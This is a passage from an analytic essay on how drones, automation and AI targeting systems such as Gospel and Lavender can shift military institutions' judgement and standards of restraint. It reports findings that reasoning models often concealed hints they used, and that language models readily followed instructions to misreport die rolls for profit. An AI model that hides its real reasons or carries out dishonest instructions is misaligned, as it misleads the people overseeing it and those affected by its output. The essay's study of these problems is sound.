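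Almost half of them coped by falling back on what the military had taught them, that a soldier serves and trusts the chain of command. One decided it was not a soldier's job to question authority. About two-fifths found a new meaning in the work. Some said that drones were more precise than older weapons or spared them the funerals of friends. One had come to feel like a soldier for the world rather than for the United States, with a task to "clean the world" of people who threatened the West. French officers in Algeria had talked much the same way. The rest, some of them recruited at gaming conventions, treated the work as a well-paid job.

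Fourteen people left, including six of the seven who had said they were there for the money. The only recent recruit who stayed was a technician who repaired the aircraft. So nearly everyone who remained had either stopped asking questions or found a larger cause. Departures like these could make a unit less likely to doubt an order even if no one in it became callous. But the sample is small, and the diarists recruited one another, so they may have been unusually troubled. Rauch and Ansari also have no figures for departures from similar units that flew manned aircraft.

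In *24/7*, an ethnography of drone operations, Elish (2018) found officers who presented the work as honourable service, although it increasingly resembled a civilian job, with talk of pay and flexible hours. Charles Moskos had seen the same tension between a calling and an occupation.

In February 2013 Leon Panetta, the outgoing Secretary of Defense, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone pilots, cyber operators and others whose actions had directly affected combat, wherever they were at the time. It would rank above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for valour under fire, and the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. Veterans' organisations and members of Congress objected, and the award was mocked as the "Nintendo medal". Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled it in April before anyone had received it. In 2016 the Pentagon introduced a small letter R, for "remote",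 to pin on existing medals.

The dispute is evidence that the link between honour and danger was still strong after a decade of drone warfare. Few critics denied that drone crews deserved some recognition, and many objected mainly to the medal's rank. Institutions can evidently use a technology heavily for years without changing whom they admire. The drawback in this case was that the people who did much of the killing belonged to a profession whose code of honour was built around courage in physical danger. That code hardly applied to their work, and it gave a drone pilot in Nevada few reasons to be proud of deciding not to shoot.

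### Does the right to kill depend on risk?

The medal's critics felt that danger makes a soldier's work honourable. The political theorist Neil Renic argues in *Asymmetric Killing* that danger also helps make killing in war permissible. Ordinarily nobody may kill a person who is not attacking anyone, yet soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are asleep or eating lunch. The traditional justification is that everyone who fights both poses a danger to the enemy and faces danger from them.

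Renic argues that this justification fails when one side fights only with drones. A recruit with a rifle in a remote valley cannot harm a drone crew in Nevada or, usually, any other American. That makes him morally much closer to a civilian, and killing him looks like an execution without a trial. The argument does not cover strikes that protect soldiers under fire or kill someone who is planning an attack, because those targets do threaten someone.

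The philosopher Bradley Strawser had already given the main reply in *Moral Predators* (2010). He starts from the principle that it is wrong to order someone to take a deadly risk that serves no purpose. We would not send a person to defuse a bomb if a robot could do it equally well, and he thinks the same of justified killing. In his view, a legitimate target has no claim to a fair fight when the cause is just, and endangering the pilot does not make an unjust killing any better. Strawser therefore thinks states have a duty to use drones, as long as drones are no worse than the alternatives at telling fighters from civilians.

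Strawser is right that fairness doesn't require giving the target a chance to shoot back, just as a police marksman need not give a hostage-taker one. But the marksman can see the hostage. Renic's argument is hard to dismiss because, if the target's threat to other people has to justify the killing, somebody must show that this particular person poses one, and membership in an armed group is weak evidence of that when the group cannot reach its enemy. Strawser's defence also requires a legitimate target, so both arguments leave much to the judgment of the institution that decides whom to strike.

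### How the CIA began hunting targets

President Gerald Ford banned assassination by the US government in 1976, after a Senate inquiry exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian suspects as extrajudicial. The CIA was helping to develop an armed Predator that summer, but its director, George Tenet, questioned whether someone in his position should operate such a weapon.

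Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture or kill members of al-Qaeda. At first the agency mostly helped to capture them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Did CIA Stop Torturing and Start Killing* quotes CIA director George Tenet as saying in December 2002 that more than 3,000 al-Qaeda operatives or associates had been detained in over 100 countries. The CIA held some prisoners in secret and tortured them. In May 2004 its inspector general criticised the interrogations, and the next month the CIA carried out its first drone strike in Pakistan.

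The journalist Mark Mazzetti connects these events, arguing that killing suspects became more attractive once holding them became legally risky. The Council on Foreign Relations finds it remarkable that, in Mazzetti's account, the CIA largely made its own decision to move from capturing to killing. The Australian soldiers who hated "catch and release" had a similar incentive to kill rather than capture.

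By 2011 the change had affected the whole agency. *CIA shifts focus to killing targets* (Miller and Tate, 2011), a Washington Post investigation, called it a "fundamental transformation". According to Inter Press Service's summary of the investigation, the agency's Counterterrorism Center had grown from 300 employees on September 11, 2001 to about 2,000, a tenth of the agency's workforce. More than a third of the agency's analysts now worked wholly or mainly in support of operations.

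About a fifth of the analysts were "targeters", who searched data for people to recruit, arrest or kill, according to an extract that the journalist Antony Loewenstein republished. The CIA had made targeting a career track about five years earlier. emptywheel's *The Death Squads "Protecting" Our Country* (2011), a hostile blog post about the investigation, quotes the head of the analytic branch as saying that for a growing number of analysts "it's not just about writing for the president".

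These figures are better evidence of changed values than a count of strikes, because they show what the agency hired and promoted people to do. An ambitious young analyst in 2011 had good reason to learn how to find people rather than how to explain Pakistani politics.

### Who could be struck

The CIA made about ten strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and the end of 2007. In 2008 Bush stopped requiring Pakistan's agreement and allowed more "signature strikes", which target unidentified people whose behaviour fits that of militants. (AI-assisted target selection relies on similar inferences.) Strikes rose at once and kept rising under Barack Obama, to more than 50 in 2009 and roughly 120 in 2010, according to ProPublica.

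Obama then tried to set firmer rules for targeted killing. The Washington Post's *Plan for hunting terrorists signals U.S. intends to keep adding names* (2012) reported that his administration had "institutionalized" the practice by turning improvised arrangements into a lasting system. The system included what officials called the disposition matrix, a database of suspects and ways to deal with them.

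In May 2013 Obama issued guidance for strikes outside war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials needed near certainty that no civilian would die. News reports later revealed that he had exempted the CIA's campaign in Pakistan from the rule about imminent threats. Even so, strikes there fell from 2011 onwards, to about three a year by 2016.

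Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. He dropped the requirement that targets pose an imminent threat, which allowed strikes on ordinary fighters, and ended the high-level review of individual strikes. In 2022 Joe Biden restored much of the central control, including presidential approval of targets outside war zones. Trump loosened the rules again early in 2025. The Coast Guard had previously arrested people on boats suspected of carrying drugs, but that September American forces began killing them.

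Two presidents tightened the rules on targeted killing while they still held a weapon against which their targets had almost no defence. This counts against the idea that such a weapon must keep loosening restraint. But each tightening was an executive decision that the next president could undo, and no president since 2001 has given up targeted killing. In July 2001 an American ambassador could still condemn the practice itself, whereas the argument now is about which people the government may kill and who must approve it.

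### What else pushed the CIA towards killing

The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and any agency that had failed to prevent them would have come under pressure to act. Politicians wanted to fight al-Qaeda without sending more soldiers to die. These pressures also affected institutions that relied much less on drones. According to another Washington Post article, quoted by emptywheel, commandos of the military's Joint Special Operations Command struck 550 targets in Afghanistan in 2008 and killed roughly 1,000 people.

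The CIA's change of role also began before the drone. Chesney (2011), in *The CIA's Counterterrorism Center as a Combatant Command*, traces the convergence of military and intelligence work back to the 1980s and argues that technology, politics and strategy accelerated it after 2001. The CIA had plotted assassinations in the 1960s, so its move into targeted killing was arguably a return to earlier practice.

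The timing also suggests that having armed drones was not enough to bring about the large campaign in Pakistan. The CIA had armed Predators from the autumn of 2001, but the campaign began only in 2008, when the president changed the rules. Drones probably did determine where the killing took place and how long it lasted. Pakistan would not accept American ground troops, and manned bombers would have put pilots at risk of capture, so hundreds of strikes there would hardly have been possible without drones.

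Priest and Arkin (2011), in *Inside the CIA's "Kill List"*, also report that every branch of the military and the CIA wanted more armed drones after seeing them work. Global Issues' *CIA's Push for Drone War Driven by Internal Needs* (2011) attributes much of the drone campaign to the agency's own interests. The career track for targeters was in place about two years before the strikes multiplied, which fits that explanation but is equally consistent with the agency preparing for work it expected presidents to demand.

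The Obama administration tried to reverse the change. Lawfare recounts that many people inside and outside government thought intelligence gathering had taken second place to operations, and that John Brennan, who became the CIA's director in 2013, urged the agency to refocus on it. The administration also planned to move drone strikes to the military, but in early 2014 Congress obstructed the transfer through a secret provision in a spending bill. Some legislators who oversaw the CIA thought the agency was more careful than the military. In 2015 Brennan removed the head of the Counterterrorism Center, who had run it for nine years while it became a paramilitary force, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Architect of CIA's drone campaign to leave post* (2015). The CIA kept its drones, and in July 2022 it used one to kill al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul.

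Secrecy made mistakes harder to correct. The CIA could not publicly discuss its strikes, and a former senior intelligence official told the Washington Post that a president who wanted to know whether the agency's covert action was working had to ask the agency. After the military killed Zemari Ahmadi and his family in Kabul, it insisted that it had hit a terrorist until news reports proved otherwise. Journalists could visit the house and talk to Ahmadi's brother. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where the CIA made most of its strikes, few reporters could reach the sites.

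## What delegation to machines does to judgement and institutional learning

In Algeria, Afghanistan and Pakistan, people decided whom to hold, strike or kill, and an inquiry with enough power could later ask them why. AI systems now take over part of such decisions. People who stop making a certain kind of decision may lose the ability to make it well. This would weaken what an institution's members practise, which is one of the four supports of its values. The institution may also lose track of why it acted as it did, and would then struggle to notice that its values have drifted. That would make premise 5 more plausible.

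### From practice to restraint

Sociologists have long used "deskilling" to describe how machinists lost skill when factories bought automatic machine tools. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked whether soldiers could lose moral skill in a similar way.

She first argues that restraint in war depends on virtue, a settled habit of acting well for the right reasons. Rules of engagement cannot foresee every situation, so somebody has to apply them to a particular village on a particular night. If nobody in the chain of command can do this well, good rules will not prevent a disaster.

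Virtue requires moral skill. An honest person wants to tell the truth and knows whom to tell, when, and how much. Without this skill, a well-meaning person will often fail, though a skilled person may still act badly.

Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire moral skill by repeatedly making the relevant kind of decision, learning from their mistakes, and accepting correction from people who already decide well. Studying the law of war does not replace this practice, and she doubts that a simulator has enough moral gravity to replace it either.

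Automation then takes the practice away. One of Vallor's examples is an algorithm developed at West Point, the US Army's academy, that ranks members of a terrorist network by their value as targets. If officers came to rely on such rankings, their only remaining task might be to pass them accurately down the chain of command.

The usual safeguard, a human supervisor who can veto what the machine proposes, may not preserve human judgement. Vallor argues that the supervisor may have a fraction of a second to decide, may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines, and will tend to defer to them. Even with plenty of time, a supervisor needs to know how to make a decision in order to correct it, and cannot have learned how in an institution where people no longer make such decisions. The first supervisors may therefore do well, because they learned to make the decisions themselves before the machines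 arrived, and the loss of skill would appear only as they retired.

Vallor assumes for the sake of argument that machines will one day use force more accurately than soldiers do. She would still regret the loss of soldiers' skill, because she values it for its own sake and because it lets a society see its soldiers as part of its moral community. But if a machine reliably spared a thousand civilians, few people would reject it to preserve the character of officers.

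Her argument is stronger for machines that work well most of the time and occasionally fail badly, because someone must notice the failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators competent and leaves them with the hardest cases.

The most questionable step in the argument is the claim that automation removes the practice. Vallor herself calls this an empirical question that depends on how an institution uses a particular technology. Office computers freed many clerks from filing for more demanding work. An AI system that handled the obvious cases could likewise give officers more time for the unclear ones, provided their superiors didn't fill that time with more cases.

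In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to decision-support systems, which only make recommendations. They point out that deferring is itself a habit, which an officer practises by accepting one recommendation after another. They also think an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence, but they expect commanders to lose access to these systems at times and to have to plan without them. They do not show that any officer has lost judgement, and they decline to say whether the Israeli commanders who used AI targeting systems in Gaza had.

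### Virtue outside the individual

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that AI could cause moral deskilling but thinks Vallor looks for it in the wrong place. He argues that she treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that only war can teach. If that were true, most soldiers could never acquire it, because they see too little combat, and a civilian parliament could not judge its own army, because its members would lack the necessary experience.

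Hovd's main example, which Vallor also admires, is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people around My Lai, and Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers to stop the killing. He had grown up in Georgia in a family that denounced racial discrimination, and he had been a scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks this upbringing helps explain what he did.

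He also cites Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 villagers in Afghanistan sent a girl of five or six to spot Scharre's sniper team for the Taliban, which arguably made her a lawful target. When the team later discussed the failed mission, nobody raised the possibility of shooting her.

These examples show that people can judge much of what happens in war by ordinary morality. But both cases were easy to judge, even though Thompson's was very hard to act on. A person supervising an AI system will more often have to decide whether a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb, and how many bystanders a strike may endanger. Ordinary decency is not enough to answer such questions, and Vallor's claim about practice is much more plausible in these cases. Her view is also compatible with parliamentary oversight. Parliaments set general rules and review conduct afterwards with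 expert help, whereas a supervisor has to judge a single case before the missile lands.

In Hovd's own account, professional virtue lies partly in roles and structures. He compares it with skill at basketball. In 1951 the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket, which reduced the advantage of tall players such as George Mikan even though the players themselves had not changed. Similarly, what a good officer needs to see and understand depends on what the army can do. A new technology can therefore leave officers without the moral understanding their role requires, even if their characters stay the same.

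Hovd's example is drones, which made air strikes cheaper, easier to train for and less politically risky, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the drone itself was unlawful and that American forces had targeted enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd objects that Koh considers the weapon in isolation and leaves out the scale of its use. People in the affected areas lived with armed aircraft circling overhead. Every strike might have satisfied the old rules while the campaign as a whole raised a question that the rules did not cover. Autonomous weapons could increase the scale much further, because they do not need a person to operate each one.

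Hovd therefore expects deskilling mainly among leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole. The CIA's history fits this. Drone crews often doubted particular strikes, but senior officials turned the intelligence agency towards hunting people.

Hovd and Vallor also disagree about what would count as a loss. Hovd thinks it is mostly harmless for moral knowledge to move from professionals into software and procedures, provided the institution still has it. Vallor would still regret that the professionals had lost it. Hovd's standard is better for judging whether an institution's values are stable, but it is demanding, because an institution that keeps its moral knowledge in software must be able to tell when the software is wrong and then change it.

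### How a state learns

The political theorist Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis have examined institutional learning in states that use AI to help decide whether to go to war. In their account, such learning has two stages. The institution first examines what it did and what followed, and commits itself to change. It then alters its rules, procedures or structure so that it will act differently even after the people involved have left. A minister's private regret about a war is therefore not enough for the state to have learned from it.

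Their example is Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and in 2009 the government announced an inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant. The inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how advice and information reach ministers, and how officials can correct a strategy that is going wrong.

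Erskine and Davis argue that a state has to be capable of such self-examination before outside criticism can change its conduct, though they do not claim that it will prevent another unjustified war. The process can also be slow. In this example, the report came 13 years after the invasion.

Chilcot's team could reconstruct the decision because people had left documents and could answer questions about them. One document was a July 2002 note in which Prime Minister Tony Blair told President Bush, "I will be with you, whatever". The team could also compare what the intelligence agencies had reported with what ministers told Parliament.

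Erskine and Davis predict that the spread of AI through every level of advice will weaken this capacity, and they describe four obstacles. They do not present a state whose learning has already declined. They were also thinking mainly of systems that find patterns in past data to make forecasts or classifications. By 2026, AI systems can also search documents, write out reasons and log each step, which makes some of the obstacles smaller and one larger.

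**Disrupted deliberation.** When software takes over a step in a decision, the people who used to check the information no longer see it, and it may become unclear who is responsible for the result. Erskine and Davis accept that this may be temporary, because an institution can reassign responsibility. That is harder if it replaces its AI models every few months. But the older arrangements were often poor. A 2004 review of British intelligence criticised how informally Blair's government had made decisions about Iraq, and a system that logs every request might have left a fuller record than the ministers did.

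**Obscured decisions.** Even the developers of an AI model often cannot explain why it produced a particular output, so an inquiry might find that a forecast was decisive but not what it was based on. Today's systems give reasons when asked, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, but these may not be the real reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now almost two years old and later ones may be more reliable, but a fluent explanation alone is weak evidence of what caused an output.

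Ministers give misleading reasons too, and inquiries check those reasons against documents and other witnesses. With an AI system, investigators can also run the same model on the same material many times, leave out one intelligence report, and see whether the advice changes, which is impossible with a minister. This requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it was reading. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, investigators have only the system's explanation. How well a decision can be understood afterwards therefore depends on what the institution keeps and what its contracts require, as well as on the technology.

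**Institutional automation bias.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. It can accumulate within an institution, as when an analyst accepts a doubtful score and passes it to a commander without mentioning the doubt. Erskine and Davis also describe a stronger form, in which the institution builds deference into its procedures. It might shorten the time for checking a forecast, and later abolish the check as redundant. This can happen even if nobody in the institution is gullible. The problem grows as the systems improve, because a check that finds one error in a thousand cases looks like a waste of money.

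Institutions with similar machines can differ in how much judgement they delegate to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, contrasts the US Army's greater reliance on automatic operation in its Patriot missile system with the US Navy's practice of leaving more of the judgement to the crews of its Aegis system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Human judgement can also fail, as it did in 1988 when the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although their own system correctly showed it climbing.

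Formal organisations already resist change. A model trained on past data may reinforce this, because it projects old patterns forward and may never suggest an option without a precedent. This concern applies to forecasting tools such as Raven Sentry, which American intelligence officers in Afghanistan trained on records of past violence to predict insurgent attacks. It applies less to general-purpose models, because they draw on far more than one army's records and a staff officer can ask them for the best case against a plan or for untried alternatives.

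If all of an army's headquarters consult the same model, they will share its blind spots. A supplier can also update the model overnight, changing the advice in every headquarters at once even though nobody in the army has reflected on anything. Institutional learning requires the institution to choose a change for reasons it understands.

### Does AI assistance weaken a skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the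 screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done on days when the system was off in the three months afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

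Deskilling is only one possible explanation. The number of examinations nearly doubled in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than before the clinics introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overestimated the benefit of AI because the unassisted doctors in them had already lost some of their skill, but a change in the patients would also explain the 25.3% rate.

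A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres hardly changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, which after adjustment was about the same as the starting rate.

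The two studies may be compatible, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is gone. This would be reassuring for an institution that abandons a system, but less so for one that keeps it for twenty years and then has it fail at a critical moment.

Professionals are already more worried about relying on AI than the evidence warrants. In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of harm from such reliance comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

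Judging whether to use force is also very different from finding growths. Finding a growth is a perceptual skill, and laboratory tests can later confirm what the doctor removed. Officers have no comparable test of whether calling off a strike was right, so they get less feedback and may not notice their judgement getting worse. But moral judgement may also be more durable than skill at finding growths, because people exercise it outside work, with their families and friends.

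Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. This explanation is more relevant to the moral case than their numbers. If they are right, the doctors could still see the growths but were not looking as hard. Similarly, an officer could keep all the relevant knowledge but stop feeling responsible for using it.

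### Delegation and dishonesty

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested moral conduct directly in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Each participant watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so anyone could make money by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

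| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost the same way. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral reluctance to lie. A person who cheats by writing a rule has to spell out the lie, such as telling the machine to report a six after rolling a two, but a person can turn a dial towards profit without specifying any lie.

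In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI agent. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. When the instructions called for full cheating, many human agents refused, even though obeying would have earned them money, but three of the four language models tested complied 98% of the time, and the fourth 79%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and an explicit ban on misreporting reduced their compliance.

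The experiments show that a form of delegation can loosen people's restraint immediately without changing their values. This differs from moral deskilling, since nobody loses moral skill in a few minutes, and the people who chose profit presumably knew what an honest report was. Military orders can be similarly vague. A commander who tells a system to disrupt an enemy network as much as possible has not said whom it should propose to kill. But only a few cents were at stake for participants, and it is uncertain how far the result extends to decisions about killing, where people know that an investigation may follow.

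Lasting change would also require an institution to reward the results of vague instructions until its members came to regard them as normal, as the Australian special forces did with planted weapons. An experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show whether this would happen.

### Who defers to the machine?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

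An officer who has taken a short course may be more credulous than one who has had no training, which seems to be a reason for more thorough training. But training may not be enough. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public who faced no real enemy. Recognising an aircraft is also a technical task, although a mistake could kill its crew. The experiment shows who is likely to defer, but it did not test how years of deferring change a person.

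A study of moral deskilling would have to follow the same people for longer. Researchers could give officers written dilemmas, like those in the study of British officers after Sandhurst, before their unit adopts a decision-support system, and similar dilemmas two years later, to be answered without the system. Officers from a unit that never had the system would answer both sets for comparison. If only the officers who had used the system became worse at noticing what mattered in a case, that would be the evidence Vallor's argument now lacks. If both groups did equally well, her claim that automation removes the necessary practice would look doubtful, at least for that kind of system.

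### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make human judgement more important. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* summarises their reasoning. AI supplies predictions, but someone must still choose what to predict, which data to collect and what to do with the answer. As predictions become easier to make, an army will make many more of them and need more judgement to go with them. Machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and good data are plentiful, but Goldfarb and Lindsay think these conditions are rare in war.

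They expect even junior personnel to need a grasp of politics and local conditions to guide AI systems. If an army becomes good at predicting the solution to one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem, and people will have to notice the change.

This is a good reason to doubt that officers will soon have nothing to decide. Vallor could still be right to worry about the supply of judgement, because Goldfarb and Lindsay are describing the need for it. An army might need better judgement from its lieutenants even though they have had less practice at it than their predecessors.

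Their assumption that machines handle only well-defined problems has also weakened. The AI systems of 2026 can work on loosely specified tasks for long periods and discuss the political consequences of a plan. An institution may then conclude that human judgement is making its decisions worse. Sánchez's review describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, barely improved physicians' scores on diagnostic cases, from 74% without it to 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%.

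Those were written cases with marked answers, and doctors who learned to use the model better might have closed the gap. Still, an army that saw a similar result in its own exercises would have a strong reason to give officers less say. If the exercises scored only speed and correct identification, they would not count the times an officer was right to ask whether the army should be striking that kind of target at all. An institution that judged its officers by those scores could remove the people who ask such questions and record the change as an improvement.

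## AI in targeting: how machine recommendations can reset what counts as acceptable

Several armies now use AI to recommend what or whom to attack, while an officer formally approves each strike. The officer can study the evidence for an hour or just glance at a name, and the laws of war set no minimum time. An army's own habits therefore largely determine how much checking it regards as enough. A tool that recommends targets faster than people can check them may change those habits.

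Israel, the United States and Ukraine provide most of the evidence so far. Some of it comes from official statements and some from soldiers who spoke anonymously, and the armies deny part of it. Whether the tool loosened the army's standard in each case depends on whether the tool came first and whether the army would have behaved much the same without it.

### How routine use can make a rule

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate conduct. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, concern what is morally right, and people argue about them in public. Procedural norms, such as efficiency or obedience to orders, concern what works inside an organisation, and few outsiders notice them. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can determine what a fundamental norm means, as well as apply it. Scholars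 usually assume that states agree on the fundamental norm first and that staff then write procedures to apply it.

A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the people who design the screen, write the training course and set the time for each check still have to decide what is appropriate. Suppose crews get used to approving targets in ten seconds and nothing goes visibly wrong. New crews would learn to do the same, and other armies would copy them for fear of falling behind. Officials who later had to explain what counts as appropriate would describe what crews already do. The standard would have fallen without anyone deciding to lower it or changing the directive's wording.

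Air defence is the best-developed example. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) summarises a study with Tom Watts that covered 28 air defence systems and several notorious failures. They argue that decades of automation gradually reduced crews' control in particular situations, until states came to accept a few seconds' supervision as human control. But an incoming missile leaves a crew only seconds to act, whatever equipment they have. The precedent is more worrying if armies apply it where they do have time, such as when they plan to bomb a house.

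Bode and Huelss (2017) mention the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War as a practice that undermined agreed norms. The US Navy dropped its rule against the practice by explicit order on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, so this is a poor example of unnoticed change. Regular audits of how long crews spend on each target might catch a slow decline in standards, but they would not stop a commander from ordering a lower standard.

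Bode and Huelss also recognise habits that work against autonomy. Armies are built around control and dislike giving it up, and the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. Public debate has had some effect too. Bode (2025) notes that various international initiatives now recognise human control over the use of force as a principle. The 2018 article proposes a mechanism and a research programme but does not measure how far any army's standards have moved.

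### Killing as a system

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) gives a reason to expect that if routine use changes standards, it will loosen them rather than make them stricter. The paper draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against mass violence. Authorisation means that a superior approves the violence, so the person who carries it out feels less responsible. Routinisation divides the work into small tasks, so people have few occasions to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation means that people stop seeing the victims as individuals.

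Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify three processes that weaken moral restraint on killing: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Operators treat the computer as an authority because they seldom understand how it reached its result, which encourages automation bias. The work becomes routine because one person labels images, another sets a threshold and a third supervises, so each can concentrate on doing a single task well. Presenting the target as a probability dehumanizes him. Renic and Schwarz also see moral value in uncertainty, since someone who is unsure who a man is has a reason to stop. Software removes that reason when it converts the doubt into a score above the threshold.

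Their historical examples include colonial wars, the Nazi camps, the body counts of Vietnam and the American drone programme, though they stress that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. They quote Barack Obama saying that the machinery of drone strikes "started becoming too easy" and that he had to remind everyone it was not target practice.

This history supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The Nazi government classified people because it intended to persecute and kill them. The camps show how an orderly system helps people carry out a murderous policy, but they don't show that the system produced the policy. Vietnam better supports the argument, because there the body count itself encouraged killing.

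The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that autonomous weapons only apply targeting rules that people have programmed, so they do not decide anything. Renic and Schwarz call such points true but incomplete. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing every rule, so perhaps nobody knows exactly which rule a system applies. Schwarz and Renic continued the exchange in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

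*Crimes of Dispassion* is mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. But Kelman's processes could also affect officers who approve a machine's recommendations, especially if they have to approve hundreds.

### Israel: Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army's Gospel system uses satellite images, intercepted communications and social media to recommend targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers. According to a December 2024 Washington Post report, the army's Lavender system scores Palestinians by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A person's score can rise if they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently change phone numbers or addresses.

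On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October, the Israeli army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while Gospel generated 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. The army said Gospel also reduced civilian casualties.

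Lavender is more disputed. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) revealed the system through the testimony of unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reported that it had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. The army replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants and that Lavender is "simply a database", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from interviews with Israeli analysts. The Washington Post, however, did its own interviews, in which three people familiar with the systems described the scores. A database can contain scores, so the army's description does not rule them out.

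According to the Post's sources, analysts once had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, then have a senior officer and a military lawyer validate it. A Lavender prediction needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence, which the army reduced to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction at all, and another source said that at times the only required check was that the target was male.

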